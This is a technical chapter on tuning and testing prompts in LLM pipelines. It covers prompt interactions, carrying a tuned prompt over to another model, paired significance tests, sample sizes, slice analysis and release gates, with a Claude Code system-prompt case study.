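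Optimizers such as TextGrad and MIPROv2 can tune all the prompts in a pipeline against the final score. *ADOPT* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument for this: prompts that look good in isolation can work poorly together, because an early step often has no information about what later steps need. Its optimizer writes several candidates for each step and searches for the combination with the best final result.

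In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang and colleagues tested this argument in a separate experiment from their comparison of six optimizers. They built pipelines of two agents, each a model call with its own prompt. The first agent processed the input, and the second used that reply to write the final answer. They generated ten varied prompts for each agent and ran all 100 pairs on 30 items. They did this for HotpotQA, XSum and MBPP (short programming problems), with both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nova Lite, for 18,000 runs in all.

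They then used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its possible sources. Some questions are harder than others under any prompt. Some versions of the first prompt do better on average, whatever the second prompt is, and the same goes for versions of the second. The interaction is the amount by which a particular pair does better or worse than those averages predict. For first prompt $i$ and second prompt $j$,

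$$I_{ij} = \bar Y_{ij} - \bar Y_{i} - \bar Y_{j} + \bar Y$$

where $\bar Y_{ij}$ is the pair's average score, $\bar Y_i$ and $\bar Y_j$ are the averages of each prompt over all its partners, and $\bar Y$ is the overall average. If every $I_{ij}$ is close to zero, a team can pick the best prompt for each stage separately. The table gives each source's share of the variation, in percent.

| Model and task | Question difficulty | First prompt | Second prompt | Interaction | Unexplained |
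|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, HotpotQA | 91.3 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 8.1 |
| Haiku, XSum | 80.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 19.0 |
| Haiku, MBPP | 19.3 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 2.15 | 77.4 |
| Nova Lite, HotpotQA | 75.1 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 24.2 |
| Nova Lite, XSum | 58.4 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 39.7 |
| Nova Lite, MBPP | 39.9 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 1.50 | 58.0 |

The interaction was never statistically significant. Its 2.15% for Haiku on MBPP looks larger than the effect of either prompt, but it is spread over 81 independent comparisons, against nine for each prompt. The test compares the average interaction with the average unexplained variation, which here has 2,871 degrees of freedom:

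$$F = \frac{2.15/81}{77.4/2871} \approx 0.98$$

Noise alone produces an $F$ of about 1, so there is no sign of any other effect. The best of the 100 pairs scored at most 3.3 points higher than the pair made from the two separately chosen winners, and picking the highest of 100 noisy scores inflates that gap.

The prompts also mattered very little, and each stage's prompt always explained less than 1% of the variation. Prompts that barely change the score can't interfere with each other much, so the result is good evidence about swapping one sensible prompt for another but weaker evidence about a rewrite that breaks something.

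Zhang and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions has made them respond more to a text's content than to its phrasing, so the first agent's style has little effect on the second. They would expect interactions with three or more stages, feedback loops, shared memory, or agents that exchange structured data instead of ordinary language. Their own pipelines had two stages and no loops, and the agents exchanged free text.

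### A renamed field

Structured data is the condition that applies to the ticket shop. Suppose its sorting prompt also extracts the order number, in a field called `order_id`, and the program copies that field into a slot of the same name in the drafting prompt. A rewriter renames the field `order_number`, which reads better. The output is still valid JSON and the category is still right, so every test of the sorting prompt passes. But the slot in the drafting prompt is empty, so the model drafts replies without the order number.

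With invented figures, the share of usable drafts might look like this:

| | Drafting slot `order_id` | Drafting slot `order_number` |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting prompt writes `order_id` | 90% | 30% |
| Sorting prompt writes `order_number` | 30% | 90% |

Each version of each prompt averages 60%, so neither prompt affects average accuracy by itself. Matching pairs score 30 points above that average and the other pairs score 30 points below it, so the whole difference comes from the interaction between the two prompts. A grid of free-text prompts contains no pairs like these.

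### Larger teams of agents

In *MAS-PromptBench*, Bai and Shi (2026) optimized prompts for larger groups of agents. They adapted GEPA to revise one agent's prompt at a time, with Qwen3.5-9B as the target model and 25 validation items. They kept the original prompts unless the new set scored higher on validation. The table shows average scores over nine tasks in reasoning, programming and tool use.

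| Arrangement | Original | Optimized | Range of changes across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 49.9 | 54.1 | −3.3 to +14.0 |
| Parallel agents that vote | 58.3 | 57.8 | −16.0 to +6.0 |
| Chain | 58.4 | 58.9 | −6.6 to +9.0 |
| Coordinator with workers | 56.2 | 57.8 | −9.0 to +14.0 |
| All agents exchange messages | 59.0 | 61.3 | 0.0 to +12.0 |

Optimization helped a single agent most, but the largest gain in the study, 24 points on a function-calling test, came from a version of the chain built with another framework. That version rose from 60% to 84%. The chain in the table scored 84% with its original prompts, and optimization lowered it to 80%. All the scores on this test are multiples of four, which suggests only 25 test items, so the 24-point gain probably came from six more correct answers.

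The gains also shrank as teams grew. On HotpotQA and a programming test, they averaged 2.4 points with two agents and 0.6 with four, but became average losses of 0.9 points with eight and 2.1 with ten. About half of this decline came from one combination, HotpotQA with a coordinator, where the score with ten agents fell from 17% to 5%.

None of this contradicts the two-agent grid, because Bai and Shi did not measure interactions. They compared the original set of prompts with the final set, so one bad prompt could have caused a loss by itself. The 16-point loss on mathematics occurred when agents worked in parallel and never read each other's output. Bai and Shi suggest that uncoordinated revisions cancelled each other out, but a lucky score on 25 validation items is at least as plausible an explanation.

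Their test of message formats seems at first to favour structured hand-offs, since optimization gained more with them. The averages over the same two tasks give a more mixed picture:

| Message format | Original | GEPA version | MIPRO version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 21.1 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
| Labelled slots | 18.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| JSON with fixed fields | 17.9 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

With GEPA, the JSON teams gained more than the free-text teams, mainly because they started lower, and they still finished slightly behind. With MIPRO, they finished ahead. The message format stayed fixed while the optimizers changed the prompts, so neither optimizer could do the kind of renaming that would break the shop's pipeline.

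### Moving a tuned prompt to another model

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which prompts were worth tuning depended on the target model. On HotpotQA, the second agent's prompt had a clear effect with Haiku, but neither prompt did with Nova Lite. On XSum, the first agent's prompt mattered only with Nova Lite. The tasks that gained from optimization also differed between the two models. Scores on HelpSteer2, the one clear success with Haiku, mostly got worse with Nova Lite. On Feedback Bench, four optimizers beat the unoptimized prompt with Nova Lite, compared with one with Haiku. The Feedback Bench gains were at most 1.5 points, so that difference may be partly noise.

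These comparisons optimized prompts afresh for each model. To find out whether a finished prompt survives a move, researchers run it unchanged on another model, and they judge the result in two ways. Let $A(M, p)$ be the accuracy of model $M$ with prompt $p$. If $p_s$ is the prompt tuned on the old model, $p_t$ one tuned on the new model and $p_0$ the untuned original, then

$$\text{gap} = A(M_t, p_s) - A(M_t, p_t), \qquad \text{gain} = A(M_t, p_s) - A(M_t, p_0)$$

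A prompt moved to a new model can have a positive gain and a negative gap, which means it helps the new model, but less than a prompt made for that model.

*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) measured the gap between a model's accuracy with another model's best prompt and with its own, using the HumanEval programming problems. Llama 3.1 70B solved 68.70% of the problems with GPT-5's best prompt and 79.47% with its own. For GPT-5 with Llama's best prompt, the gap was only 2.44 points, or four problems. OpenAI's o3 solved 92.27% with a prompt tuned for GPT-4o and 98.37% with its own. These gaps show how much a team could gain by retuning, but they do not show that the old prompts did harm.

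A prompt tuned on one model usually improves accuracy on another, but only slightly. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* tested 49 combinations of a tuned prompt and a different model. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt tuned on Jev 1.13, a system that picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, helped all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%, higher than any optimizer's average when run on DeepSeek itself. The prompt tuned on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered accuracy on five of the other seven. A large gain on one model is therefore a poor predictor of how well a prompt will work on others.

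The task matters too. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) had a large model write short advice for four small models. The advice was based on cases where reasoning had changed an answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In 228 tests, they then gave each small model the advice written for the others. The table shows the average gain in points.

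| Task | Model's own advice | Another model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which error a program raises | +6.0 | +4.4 |
| Writing programs | +3.6 | +2.7 |
| Working out a program's input | +3.5 | −0.7 |
| Predicting a program's output | +0.8 | −0.7 |

Advice moved from one model to another fixed 47.3% of the errors that only the new model had made and 21.3% of those that both models had made. If advice transferred because models make the same mistakes, we would expect the opposite pattern. Perhaps the shared errors were on harder problems.

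Other measurements are just as mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved optimized prompts between models on a test of logical inference and reports an average loss of 1.4%, with about 90% of answers unchanged. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually improved results on Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1, though generally by less than on DeepSeek, and a few made results worse. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), instructions learned on a smaller model raised a larger model's score on a bracket-matching task from 72.5% to 80%.

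A good optimizer can matter more than tuning on the model that will use the prompt. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), the paper's own method tuned one prompt on each of three other vision models, and these prompts scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher on Qwen3.5-4B than a prompt TextGrad had tuned on Qwen3.5-4B itself. The paper's method did better still when it tuned directly on Qwen3.5-4B.

The closest case to the shop's is Verint's question-answering product. Casey and colleagues took a prompt tuned for Claude 3 Haiku and ran it, almost unchanged, on nine other models that could produce the required XML. Six were clearly more accurate than Haiku on both test sets. This is mostly because they are better models, but the old prompt evidently did not reduce their accuracy much.

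They then tried to adapt the prompt to one of the six, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and found no version that was clearly better. Amazon's own prompt optimizer lowered correctness on HotpotQA by 3.3 points. MIPROv2's prompts did better on the company's questions, but the model declined to answer more often and HotpotQA did not improve. When the model changes, leaving a prompt that already works as it is is worth considering.

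A change of model can also expose an old defect in a prompt. The answer-first format greatly reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy on school maths but made little difference to GPT-4.1 mini, though that model was tested on different problems. A team that moves to a smaller model to save money could therefore lose accuracy because of a flaw in the prompt that had little effect on the larger one.

### Which parts need adapting

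Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, divide a prompt into its task rules, its output structure and the conventions of a particular provider, such as where instructions go and how to mark off sections. At Amazon, they found that the task rules transferred reliably between models, while the other two parts often had to be revised. Their system therefore copies the rules word for word and tries new versions only of the other two parts. It rejects any version whose output does not parse, and returns to the last stable prompt if validation results drop too far.

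They tested it on extracting product details from a catalogue. With text input, Nova Lite's F1 score rose from 75.05% with a standard prompt to 76.50%, about the same as with a prompt that experts had adapted by hand (76.61%). The comparison is between whole prompts, so it does not show whether the rules themselves transferred. Freezing the rules is still a sensible precaution, because it would protect rule 2 of the ticket prompt from a rewriter that is only supposed to fix the JSON. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) warns that when an optimizer moves an expert's prompt to a new model by correcting errors alone, it can quickly overwrite instructions the prompt depends on.

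Changing the model caused interface problems in Tursio's search product, which runs a long chain of prompts. *Prompt Migration* reports that each query sets off 33 model calls on average. If all 33 had to succeed and each failed once in a thousand times, about 3% of queries would fail. The company's old prompts passed all its tests with GPT-4-32k, 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes returned the wrong format, or a message such as "could not find", which the next program could not parse. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and did not infer what the prompts left unsaid.

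One old prompt for extracting database filters contained three short instructions and some examples. The new version specifies the brackets, the separators and what to return when there are no filters. With rewritten prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

### How migration tools compare two models

*RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for finding what changes when a developer moves a prompt to a new model. The tool runs the old and new models on the same inputs and scores both sets of outputs. It can hide every item whose two scores differ by less than a tolerance the developer sets, so the developer can read the remaining pairs of outputs side by side.

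The developer can also have GPT-4 read both groups of outputs and describe how they differ on a point the developer cares about, for instance that the new summaries leave out dates. GPT-3.5 then marks the outputs that have that fault, and the developer can turn the description into an automatic check for later versions of the prompt.

In a study, 12 participants found 165 errors with the tool and 86 with a spreadsheet in the same time. The marking step was much weaker. On artificial data, 69% of the outputs it marked had the fault, but it marked only 38% of all the outputs that had the fault. Newer models would probably do better, but a developer should not assume that an unmarked output is correct.

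Such a tool detects differences, but a different answer may be a better one. When one stage passes its output to another, however, the next program often needs that output to stay the same, and a tolerant scorer can miss a change. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) reports that a change of commercial model lowered scores on an instruction-following test by 3.9 points under strict scoring and by 0.04 under loose scoring.

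Tursio's team runs 110 test questions, derived from production workloads, on the new model. It then rewrites only the prompts behind the failures, using the provider's guide to the model. The team repeats this until every question passes, then runs the older regression tests. If any of those fail, it adds new test questions and repeats the process.

### What to record and retest

A team can do this only if it knows what each prompt was made for. The shop could keep a short record beside every prompt:

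```
prompt:           sort-tickets, version 14
tuned on:         model, dated version, settings
output contract:  category, order_id
read by:          routing program; draft-reply, version 6
last chain test:  date, test set, results
```

Only the fourth line would have caught the renamed field. Zhang and colleagues' grid suggests that the shop can usually improve its two prompts separately and skip the joint search, but it should still run the whole chain, from ticket to drafted reply, whenever a prompt or a model changes. That includes replacing the model behind only one stage, since the other stage has never been tested with the new model.

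If both stages change at once and the drafts get worse, testing all four combinations of the old and new versions will help locate the fault. If the new version of one stage gives worse drafts with both versions of the other, that stage has a problem of its own. If only the mixed pairs fail, the problem is in the hand-off between the stages.

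## Testing a prompt change before release

Suppose the shop has to decide whether to use a rewritten sorting prompt. The procedure below takes some work the first time, but most of it can then run automatically for every later change.

1. Freeze the original prompt, the model version and the settings.
2. List every requirement, and write a check in ordinary code for each one that code can test.
3. Collect ordinary tickets, rare cases and past failures that nobody used to write or choose the new prompt.
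4. Run the original prompt twice to find the noise floor.
5. Run both prompts on the same tickets.
6. Read every regression.
7. Decide by a rule written down beforehand.
8. Release the new prompt to a small share of tickets, with a way back.

A test that compares two prompts should keep the model and any search collection constant. Freezing the model means using its dated name, because a provider can change which model a general name refers to. Ma and colleagues note that OpenAI had done this twice with `gpt-3.5-turbo` by November 2023, without any change that developers could see. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that new documents in a system's search collection can also alter its behaviour while the code stays the same.

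### Reading replies before writing checks

Some requirements are missing from the prompt and known only to the people who use the output. *Should I stop writing prompts manually in favor of automated tools?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) argues that a team should find these by reading replies and taking notes before it automates anything. An optimizer raises a score that is already defined, so it can reduce known errors but can't discover new kinds. People also change their criteria once they have seen real outputs, which Husain and Shankar call criteria drift. They recommend leaving prompt optimization until the final improvements, after a team has good tests.

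This advice comes from practitioners rather than from an experiment. A staff member reading drafted replies would probably notice within the first few if one promised a refund nobody had approved. A rewriter such as GEPA also reads replies, and much faster than a person, but a score that covers only the category would not lead it to fix that mistake.

Once the shop knows its requirements, the checks can be short. This one covers the output contract and the category:

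```
CATEGORIES = ["billing", "refund", "delivery", "account", "other"]

def check(reply, expected):
    try:
        data = json.loads(reply)
    except ValueError:
        return "not JSON"
    if not isinstance(data, dict) or set(data) != {"category"}:
        return "wrong fields"
    if data["category"] not in CATEGORIES:
        return "unknown category"
    if data["category"] != expected:
        return "wrong category"
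    return "right"
```

It returns a reason instead of just pass or fail, so the shop can tell a broken format from a bad decision. The two numbered rules don't need their own code, only enough tickets that they apply to.

### Choosing the tickets

The main set should be a random sample of recent tickets, because its average score is supposed to predict the average score in use. Rare cases belong in separate sets. If the shop added 40 reports of unrecognised charges to 200 ordinary tickets, those reports would make up a sixth of the test but only about one in 50 incoming tickets.

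The set of past failures grows over time. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a marketing assistant whose test bank grew from 59 to 133 scenarios in four weeks, partly because failures that block a release become new scenarios. The assistant's success rate drifted down over the same period, which Maiorano attributes to harder tests. Scores from different versions of a test bank are therefore not comparable, so the shop has to rerun the original prompt whenever it adds tickets.

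### The noise floor

The numbers in this example are invented. The shop runs the original prompt twice on 200 ordinary tickets, and nine outcomes change, five for the worse and four for the better. With the new prompt, accuracy rises from 72% to 78%, with 30 recoveries and 18 regressions. The new prompt changes 48 outcomes, compared with nine for the rerun, so it clearly affects how the model sorts tickets.

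The shop shouldn't subtract the nine from the 48, because the test described below already allows for random variation in the replies. The noise floor helps the shop judge single tickets. If a rerun had changed 40 outcomes, most of the 18 regressions could be due to chance, and the shop would learn little from reading them.

To find out whether a regression is stable, the shop can run it several more times under both prompts. Many regressions are stable. Ma and colleagues ran the same inputs 20 times with some randomness, and the model was completely consistent in 63.8% of their regressions. The shop should rerun the recoveries as well. If it reran only the regressions and dropped those that came out right the second time, the new prompt's score would rise by luck. For the same reason, it should decide in advance which of the two original runs to use for the comparison.

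### McNemar's test

Of the 200 tickets, 126 are right under both prompts and 26 are wrong under both. Those 152 carry no information about which prompt is better. McNemar's test uses only the 48 that changed and asks how often chance would split them as unevenly as 30 to 18 if both directions were equally likely. With $R$ recoveries and $G$ regressions, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(R-G)^2}{R+G} = \frac{(30-18)^2}{48} = 3.0$$

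which gives a p-value of about 0.08. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives about 0.11. Either way, the result misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and the shop has not shown that the new prompt is better.

The exact version of the test matters most when few outcomes change. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses it when fewer than 25 items change. A small test can detect a large, one-sided effect. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method fixes eight of 20 items and breaks one, which gives an exact p-value of 0.04. Even in a large test, the choice of version can determine whether a close result falls below the usual 0.05 threshold. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found a gap of 0.46 points between two models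 on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049 by the approximate test and 0.054 by the exact one.

A confidence interval is more useful than the p-value, because it gives the range of true changes that fit the data:

$$\frac{R-G}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{(R+G)-(R-G)^2/n}}{n} = 6.0 \pm 6.7 \text{ points}$$

The true change probably lies between −0.7 and +12.7 points.

### Showing that a prompt is not worse

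If a new prompt is shorter or works on a model that costs less, the shop may only need it to be about as accurate as the old one. A p-value above 0.05 does not establish this, because a test with too few examples can also produce one when the new prompt is less accurate. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the usual remedy, a non-inferiority test. The shop first sets a margin, which is the largest loss of accuracy it would accept. The new prompt passes if every value in the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is better than that loss.

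With a margin of 2 points, the shop's new prompt passes because the lower end of the interval, −0.7, is above −2. This shows that the new prompt is at most slightly worse than the old one. It isn't shown to be better, because the interval includes zero.

The shop has to choose the margin before it sees the results, because afterwards it could pick one that the prompt passes. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions for software, also uses 2 points but advises a smaller margin where a wrong action costs much more than a human review. Misrouting a fraud report would be one such error.

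### How many tickets a test needs

Let $c$ be the churn as a share of all tickets and $\delta$ the true gain. To have an 80% chance of finding that gain significant at the 5% level, the shop needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(c-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

tickets. At 24% churn, a gain of 3 points requires about 2,100. The 200 in the example are enough only for gains of nearly 10 points.

Churn matters as much as the number of tickets. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two methods on 200 questions, of which 35 change, and calculates that the test could reliably detect only a difference of at least 8.3 points. Other changes in the study affected 2.5% to 7.5% of the questions, and a gain of 3 points among these was stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points with more churn. The next table applies the formula to three levels of churn, and its last column uses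 the same reasoning for a non-inferiority test.

| Churn | To detect a 3-point gain | To detect a 5-point gain | To show that an equally good prompt is at most 2 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 430 | 150 | 980 |
| 12% | 1,040 | 370 | 2,350 |
| 24% | 2,090 | 750 | 4,710 |

The numbers in the last column are the largest, so a team that wants to switch to a cheaper prompt without losing accuracy needs more tickets than one hoping for a clear improvement. Small edits also take far fewer tickets to test than full rewrites if they change fewer answers.

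Running both prompts on the same tickets reduces the number of tickets needed. Kotawala calculated that across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard, a formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired test. But people who try to adapt calculators built for separate samples can end up testing too few items. In Kotawala's example, distinguishing 65% from 60% accuracy takes 1,028 items, but a natural-looking correction for pairing gives only 515 with three of the five tools checked.

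Similar tickets provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, so the formula overstates their weight. If 60 of the 200 tickets concern one lost lorry, they are closer to a single piece of evidence than to 60. On another leaderboard, the data could not separate four of the nine pairs of neighbouring ranks. That rose to six when Kotawala allowed for similarity between questions in the same school subject.

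In a test of 2,100 tickets, staff have to label only those on which the two prompts disagree, perhaps 500 or 600 at 24% churn. If both prompts choose the same category, they are both right or both wrong, so a label would not affect the comparison. Staff should label the tickets without knowing which prompt gave which answer. This method measures the difference in accuracy between the prompts, but not the accuracy of either one.

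### Testing by slice

The shop's overall result looks good enough to release. Here are the same 200 tickets by their correct category.

| Correct category | Tickets | Recoveries | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 80 | 17 | 3 |
| Refund | 50 | 4 | 11 |
| Billing | 40 | 6 | 2 |
| Account | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| **All** | 200 | 30 | 18 |

The new prompt is much better at recognizing delivery problems but seems worse at refunds, where accuracy falls by 14 points. The exact p-value for refunds is 0.12, so chance could explain the loss, but reading the tickets shows that the rewrite has lost rule 1. Nine of the 11 regressions are long complaints about a parcel that end by asking for the money back.

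Reading the tickets also turns up wrong labels. A staff member may have filed a ticket under the wrong team, in which case the new prompt's answer is correct. The shop should check the labels of the recoveries just as carefully, or it will correct only the labeling mistakes that count against the new prompt.

Ma and colleagues based their recommendation to use slices on toxicity tests in which model updates had uneven effects. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and model update. One update lowered accuracy by an average of 16.8 points on GitHub discussions and raised it by 11.8 points on general web comments, so an average over both sets would have hidden most of the change. Among the toxic discussions, severe cases made up 54.1% of the total but 66.7% of the regressions, and insults aimed at somebody's code made up 21.6% of the total but 33.3% of the regressions. There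 were only 74 toxic discussions, so these subgroups are small.

Small slices are a general problem. The software for *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether models treat groups fairly, labels any slice below 25 pairs an "insufficient sample" and reports an interval but no test. Even with 50 pairs, a test can detect only strong effects. A three-to-one imbalance becomes detectable when about 30 pairs change, or 60% of the set.

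A significance test is a poor safeguard for the shop's 40 reports of unrecognised charges. If the new prompt broke five of them and fixed none, the exact p-value would still be 0.06. Finding no regressions in the 40 tickets doesn't rule out a problem either, because a prompt that breaks 7% of such tickets would break none of the 40 about one time in 20. With a set this small and important, a person should review every failure and decide whether to release the change.

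### Finding slices automatically

Ma and colleagues could divide the discussions by topic because earlier researchers had tagged them. Most test sets have no such tags. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, form the slices automatically and then run a few items from each to predict which ones a change has damaged. Their method is for agents, and it works as follows:

1. Run the old version on the whole test set and keep the logs. From each log, calculate ten measures of how the agent worked, such as the share of steps it spent on testing and whether it edited the same files as the correct solution.
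2. Use an evolutionary search to group the items into slices. Items in a slice should have similar measures, and the agent should have solved nearly all of them or nearly none.
3. After a change, run only one to four items from each slice on the new version.
4. Predict whether each slice got worse, got better or stayed the same, from the change in its failure rate and the share of it that was run.
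5. Rank the slices, with predicted regressions first.

Muse and colleagues tested four prompt changes on 500 programming tasks. Two were edits that developers had made to the prompt of mini-SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. The first edit reworded the instructions for submitting finished work and renamed the command for it. The share of tasks solved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%, and 28 of 52 slices got worse. The second edit replaced a strict text format for commands with tool calls. The share of tasks solved rose from 37.8% to 62.4%, but 12 of 60 slices got worse.

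With 52 slices, the method needs 52 to 208 runs of the new version instead of 500. Its ranking was 7.7% to 49.5% better than a random order, measured by how early the damaged slices appeared, and it did best on the two prompt edits.

These results are promising but probably make the method look better than it is. A slice counted as worse if it failed even one more task, and the researchers did not run the old version twice, so some slices may have counted as worse by chance. They also report only the best of 12 variants of the method for each change. For one change of model, with a single item per slice, the weakest variant did worse than a random order. A team can use the ranking to decide where to look first, but not to conclude that the remaining slices are safe.

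Sorting 200 short tickets costs the shop so little that it can run them all. CASPER is more useful when each test item requires a long session with a coding agent.

### Checks that use a model

Code can't decide whether a drafted reply is polite or promises too much, so teams often have a language model grade such outputs. The grader's mistakes make a real gain look smaller and harder to detect. Suppose it judges 90% of good replies and 90% of bad replies correctly, and its mistakes on the two prompts are independent. Then a true gain of 3 points shows up as only 2.4 points. The grader also adds churn, because its verdicts will differ on 18% of the tickets where the two replies are both good or both bad. If the true churn is 5%, the number of tickets needed to detect the gain rises from 430 to about 2,900.

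Testing on more tickets reduces the effect of the grader's random mistakes, but not of its biases. If the grader gives longer replies higher scores and the new prompt produces longer replies, its scores will favor the new prompt however many tickets the shop uses. To check for this, the shop can have staff grade a sample of replies from each prompt, then compare the grader's error rates on the two samples.

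*AltRA-Test* (2026) formalizes such a check by testing whether agreement among a panel of human annotators falls by more than a set margin when the model replaces one of them. A team can run the test separately for each group of annotators, but the more groups there are, the less likely the model is to pass for all of them.

A grader that reads only the reply misses some failures. In Maiorano's study, a model judge and the release gate agreed only slightly on 60 cases, with a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Maiorano attributes most of the disagreement to slow responses and requests sent to the wrong component, neither of which shows in the text. The judge also found weak content that the coded checks had missed, so the shop needs both kinds of check for its drafts.

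### Designing the gate

A gate is a rule for deciding from the test results whether to release a prompt, and the obvious rules work badly on 200 tickets. The table shows each rule's chance of releasing a prompt that is truly 2 points worse and its chance of releasing one that is truly 3 points better, at 24% churn. The figures use a normal approximation.

| Rule | Decision in the example | Releases a prompt 2 points worse | Releases a prompt 3 points better |
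|---|---|---|---|
| No regressions at all | Block | Almost never | Almost never |
| Average must not fall | Release | 28% | 81% |
| Must be significantly better | Block | Under 1% | 14% |
| Must not be significantly worse | Release | 92% | Over 99% |
| At most 2 points worse, by the interval | Release | 2.5% | 30% |

A test that allows no correct answer to become wrong rejects good prompts, because some answers change by chance. If each of 160 correct answers had a 1% chance of becoming wrong on a rerun, the original prompt would fail the test 80% of the time when compared with itself. Han and Kim's first gate failed partly for this reason.

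Rules based on the average let too many bad prompts through, and the rule that blocks only statistically significant harm is worse. That rule also gets easier to pass as the test gets smaller. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated a model upgrade with 32 slices of 512 items each. One slice was 2.2 points worse, just beyond the tolerance of 2 points. A rule that blocked only detected harm released the upgrade in 99.7% of trials, while a rule that required evidence of non-inferiority on every slice released it in 2.6%.

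The strict gate can reject prompts that are better than the old one. When Zhang, Wu and Qian applied a cautious version to small networks that read handwritten digits, with only about 36 test images per digit, it rejected every candidate, including some that averaged about 95.5% accuracy against 94.8% for the old network. The shop would have the same trouble if it demanded proof for each of its five categories. With 2,100 tickets, the last rule in the table would release a prompt that is 3 points better more than 99% of the time, but that figure covers only the overall score.

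A workable gate for the shop therefore treats different failures differently:

- For the output contract, it allows no more parser failures than the noise floor.
- For overall accuracy, it uses the non-inferiority margin.
- For large categories, it flags any fall of more than a few points, and a person reads the regressions.
- For rare and costly cases, a person reads every failure.

A gate can also hold a release for a person to examine, as Maiorano's does, instead of only promoting it or rolling it back. In the first two runs, the assistant completed 100% of its tasks, but only half of the answers that needed a source had one, so the gate rolled both builds back. Without the check on sources, it would have promoted all 38 runs. This illustrates why a gate needs several measures, but two early failures of the same kind are little evidence of how well the gate works in general. Its thresholds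 were also fixed, such as 80% of tasks completed. A release that lowered the success rate from 98% to 81% would pass, so the shop should compare each new prompt with the old one.

In the example, the new prompt passes on overall accuracy, but the shop doesn't release it because of the refund tickets. The shop keeps using the old prompt until a new version passes. It puts rule 1 back and tests again on new tickets, because if it kept editing and retesting on the same 200, some version would eventually pass by luck. In another of Zhang, Wu and Qian's simulations, a gate tested 100 candidates that were all slightly too bad, and at least one got through in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the error allowance among the candidates cut this to 3.0%.

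Small permitted losses can also add up. Five releases in a row could each score 2 points lower than the last and still pass, for a total loss of 10 points. The shop can prevent this by also comparing each new prompt with one fixed older version.

### A change that passed its tests

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a prompt change, released in April 2026, that had passed weeks of testing but turned out to lower quality. To prepare its coding agent, Claude Code, for Claude Opus 4.7, a new and rather wordy model, the company added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every session. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail.

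Anthropic's chosen evaluations showed no regressions, so it released the line with the new model on 16 April. While investigating complaints that users had been making about Claude Code since early March, its engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

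The line can explain only some of the complaints, because they began before it was added. Anthropic had also lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March and, on 26 March, introduced a bug that made the model lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions. Anthropic says the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes. It doesn't give the number of tasks or a margin of error for the 3% drop, and with enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance. Chance is less likely here because the drop appeared with two models.

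According to InfoQ (2026), testing missed the line because the test suite was too narrow. The sample sizes above suggest that tests can easily miss such a line. Even if the line changed the outcome of only one task in ten, a test would need almost 900 tasks to detect a 3-point drop reliably.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to this system prompt, and it continues to test the effect of individual lines. If a change might make the model less capable, Anthropic also adds a waiting period and releases the change gradually.

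Later that year, Anthropic made a much larger cut to the same prompt. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Anthropic's Tariq Shihipar as saying that the newer Fable 5 models "want a smaller system prompt" and reports his view that examples can hold them back. According to Ashley (2026), in *Anthropic's 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt*, the company reported no measurable loss on its internal coding evaluations. That may well be right, and it suggests that many instructions become unnecessary when the model changes. But the 25-word limit had also passed its tests without a visible loss, so how reassuring this result is depends on how small a loss the evaluations could detect.

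### Releasing gradually

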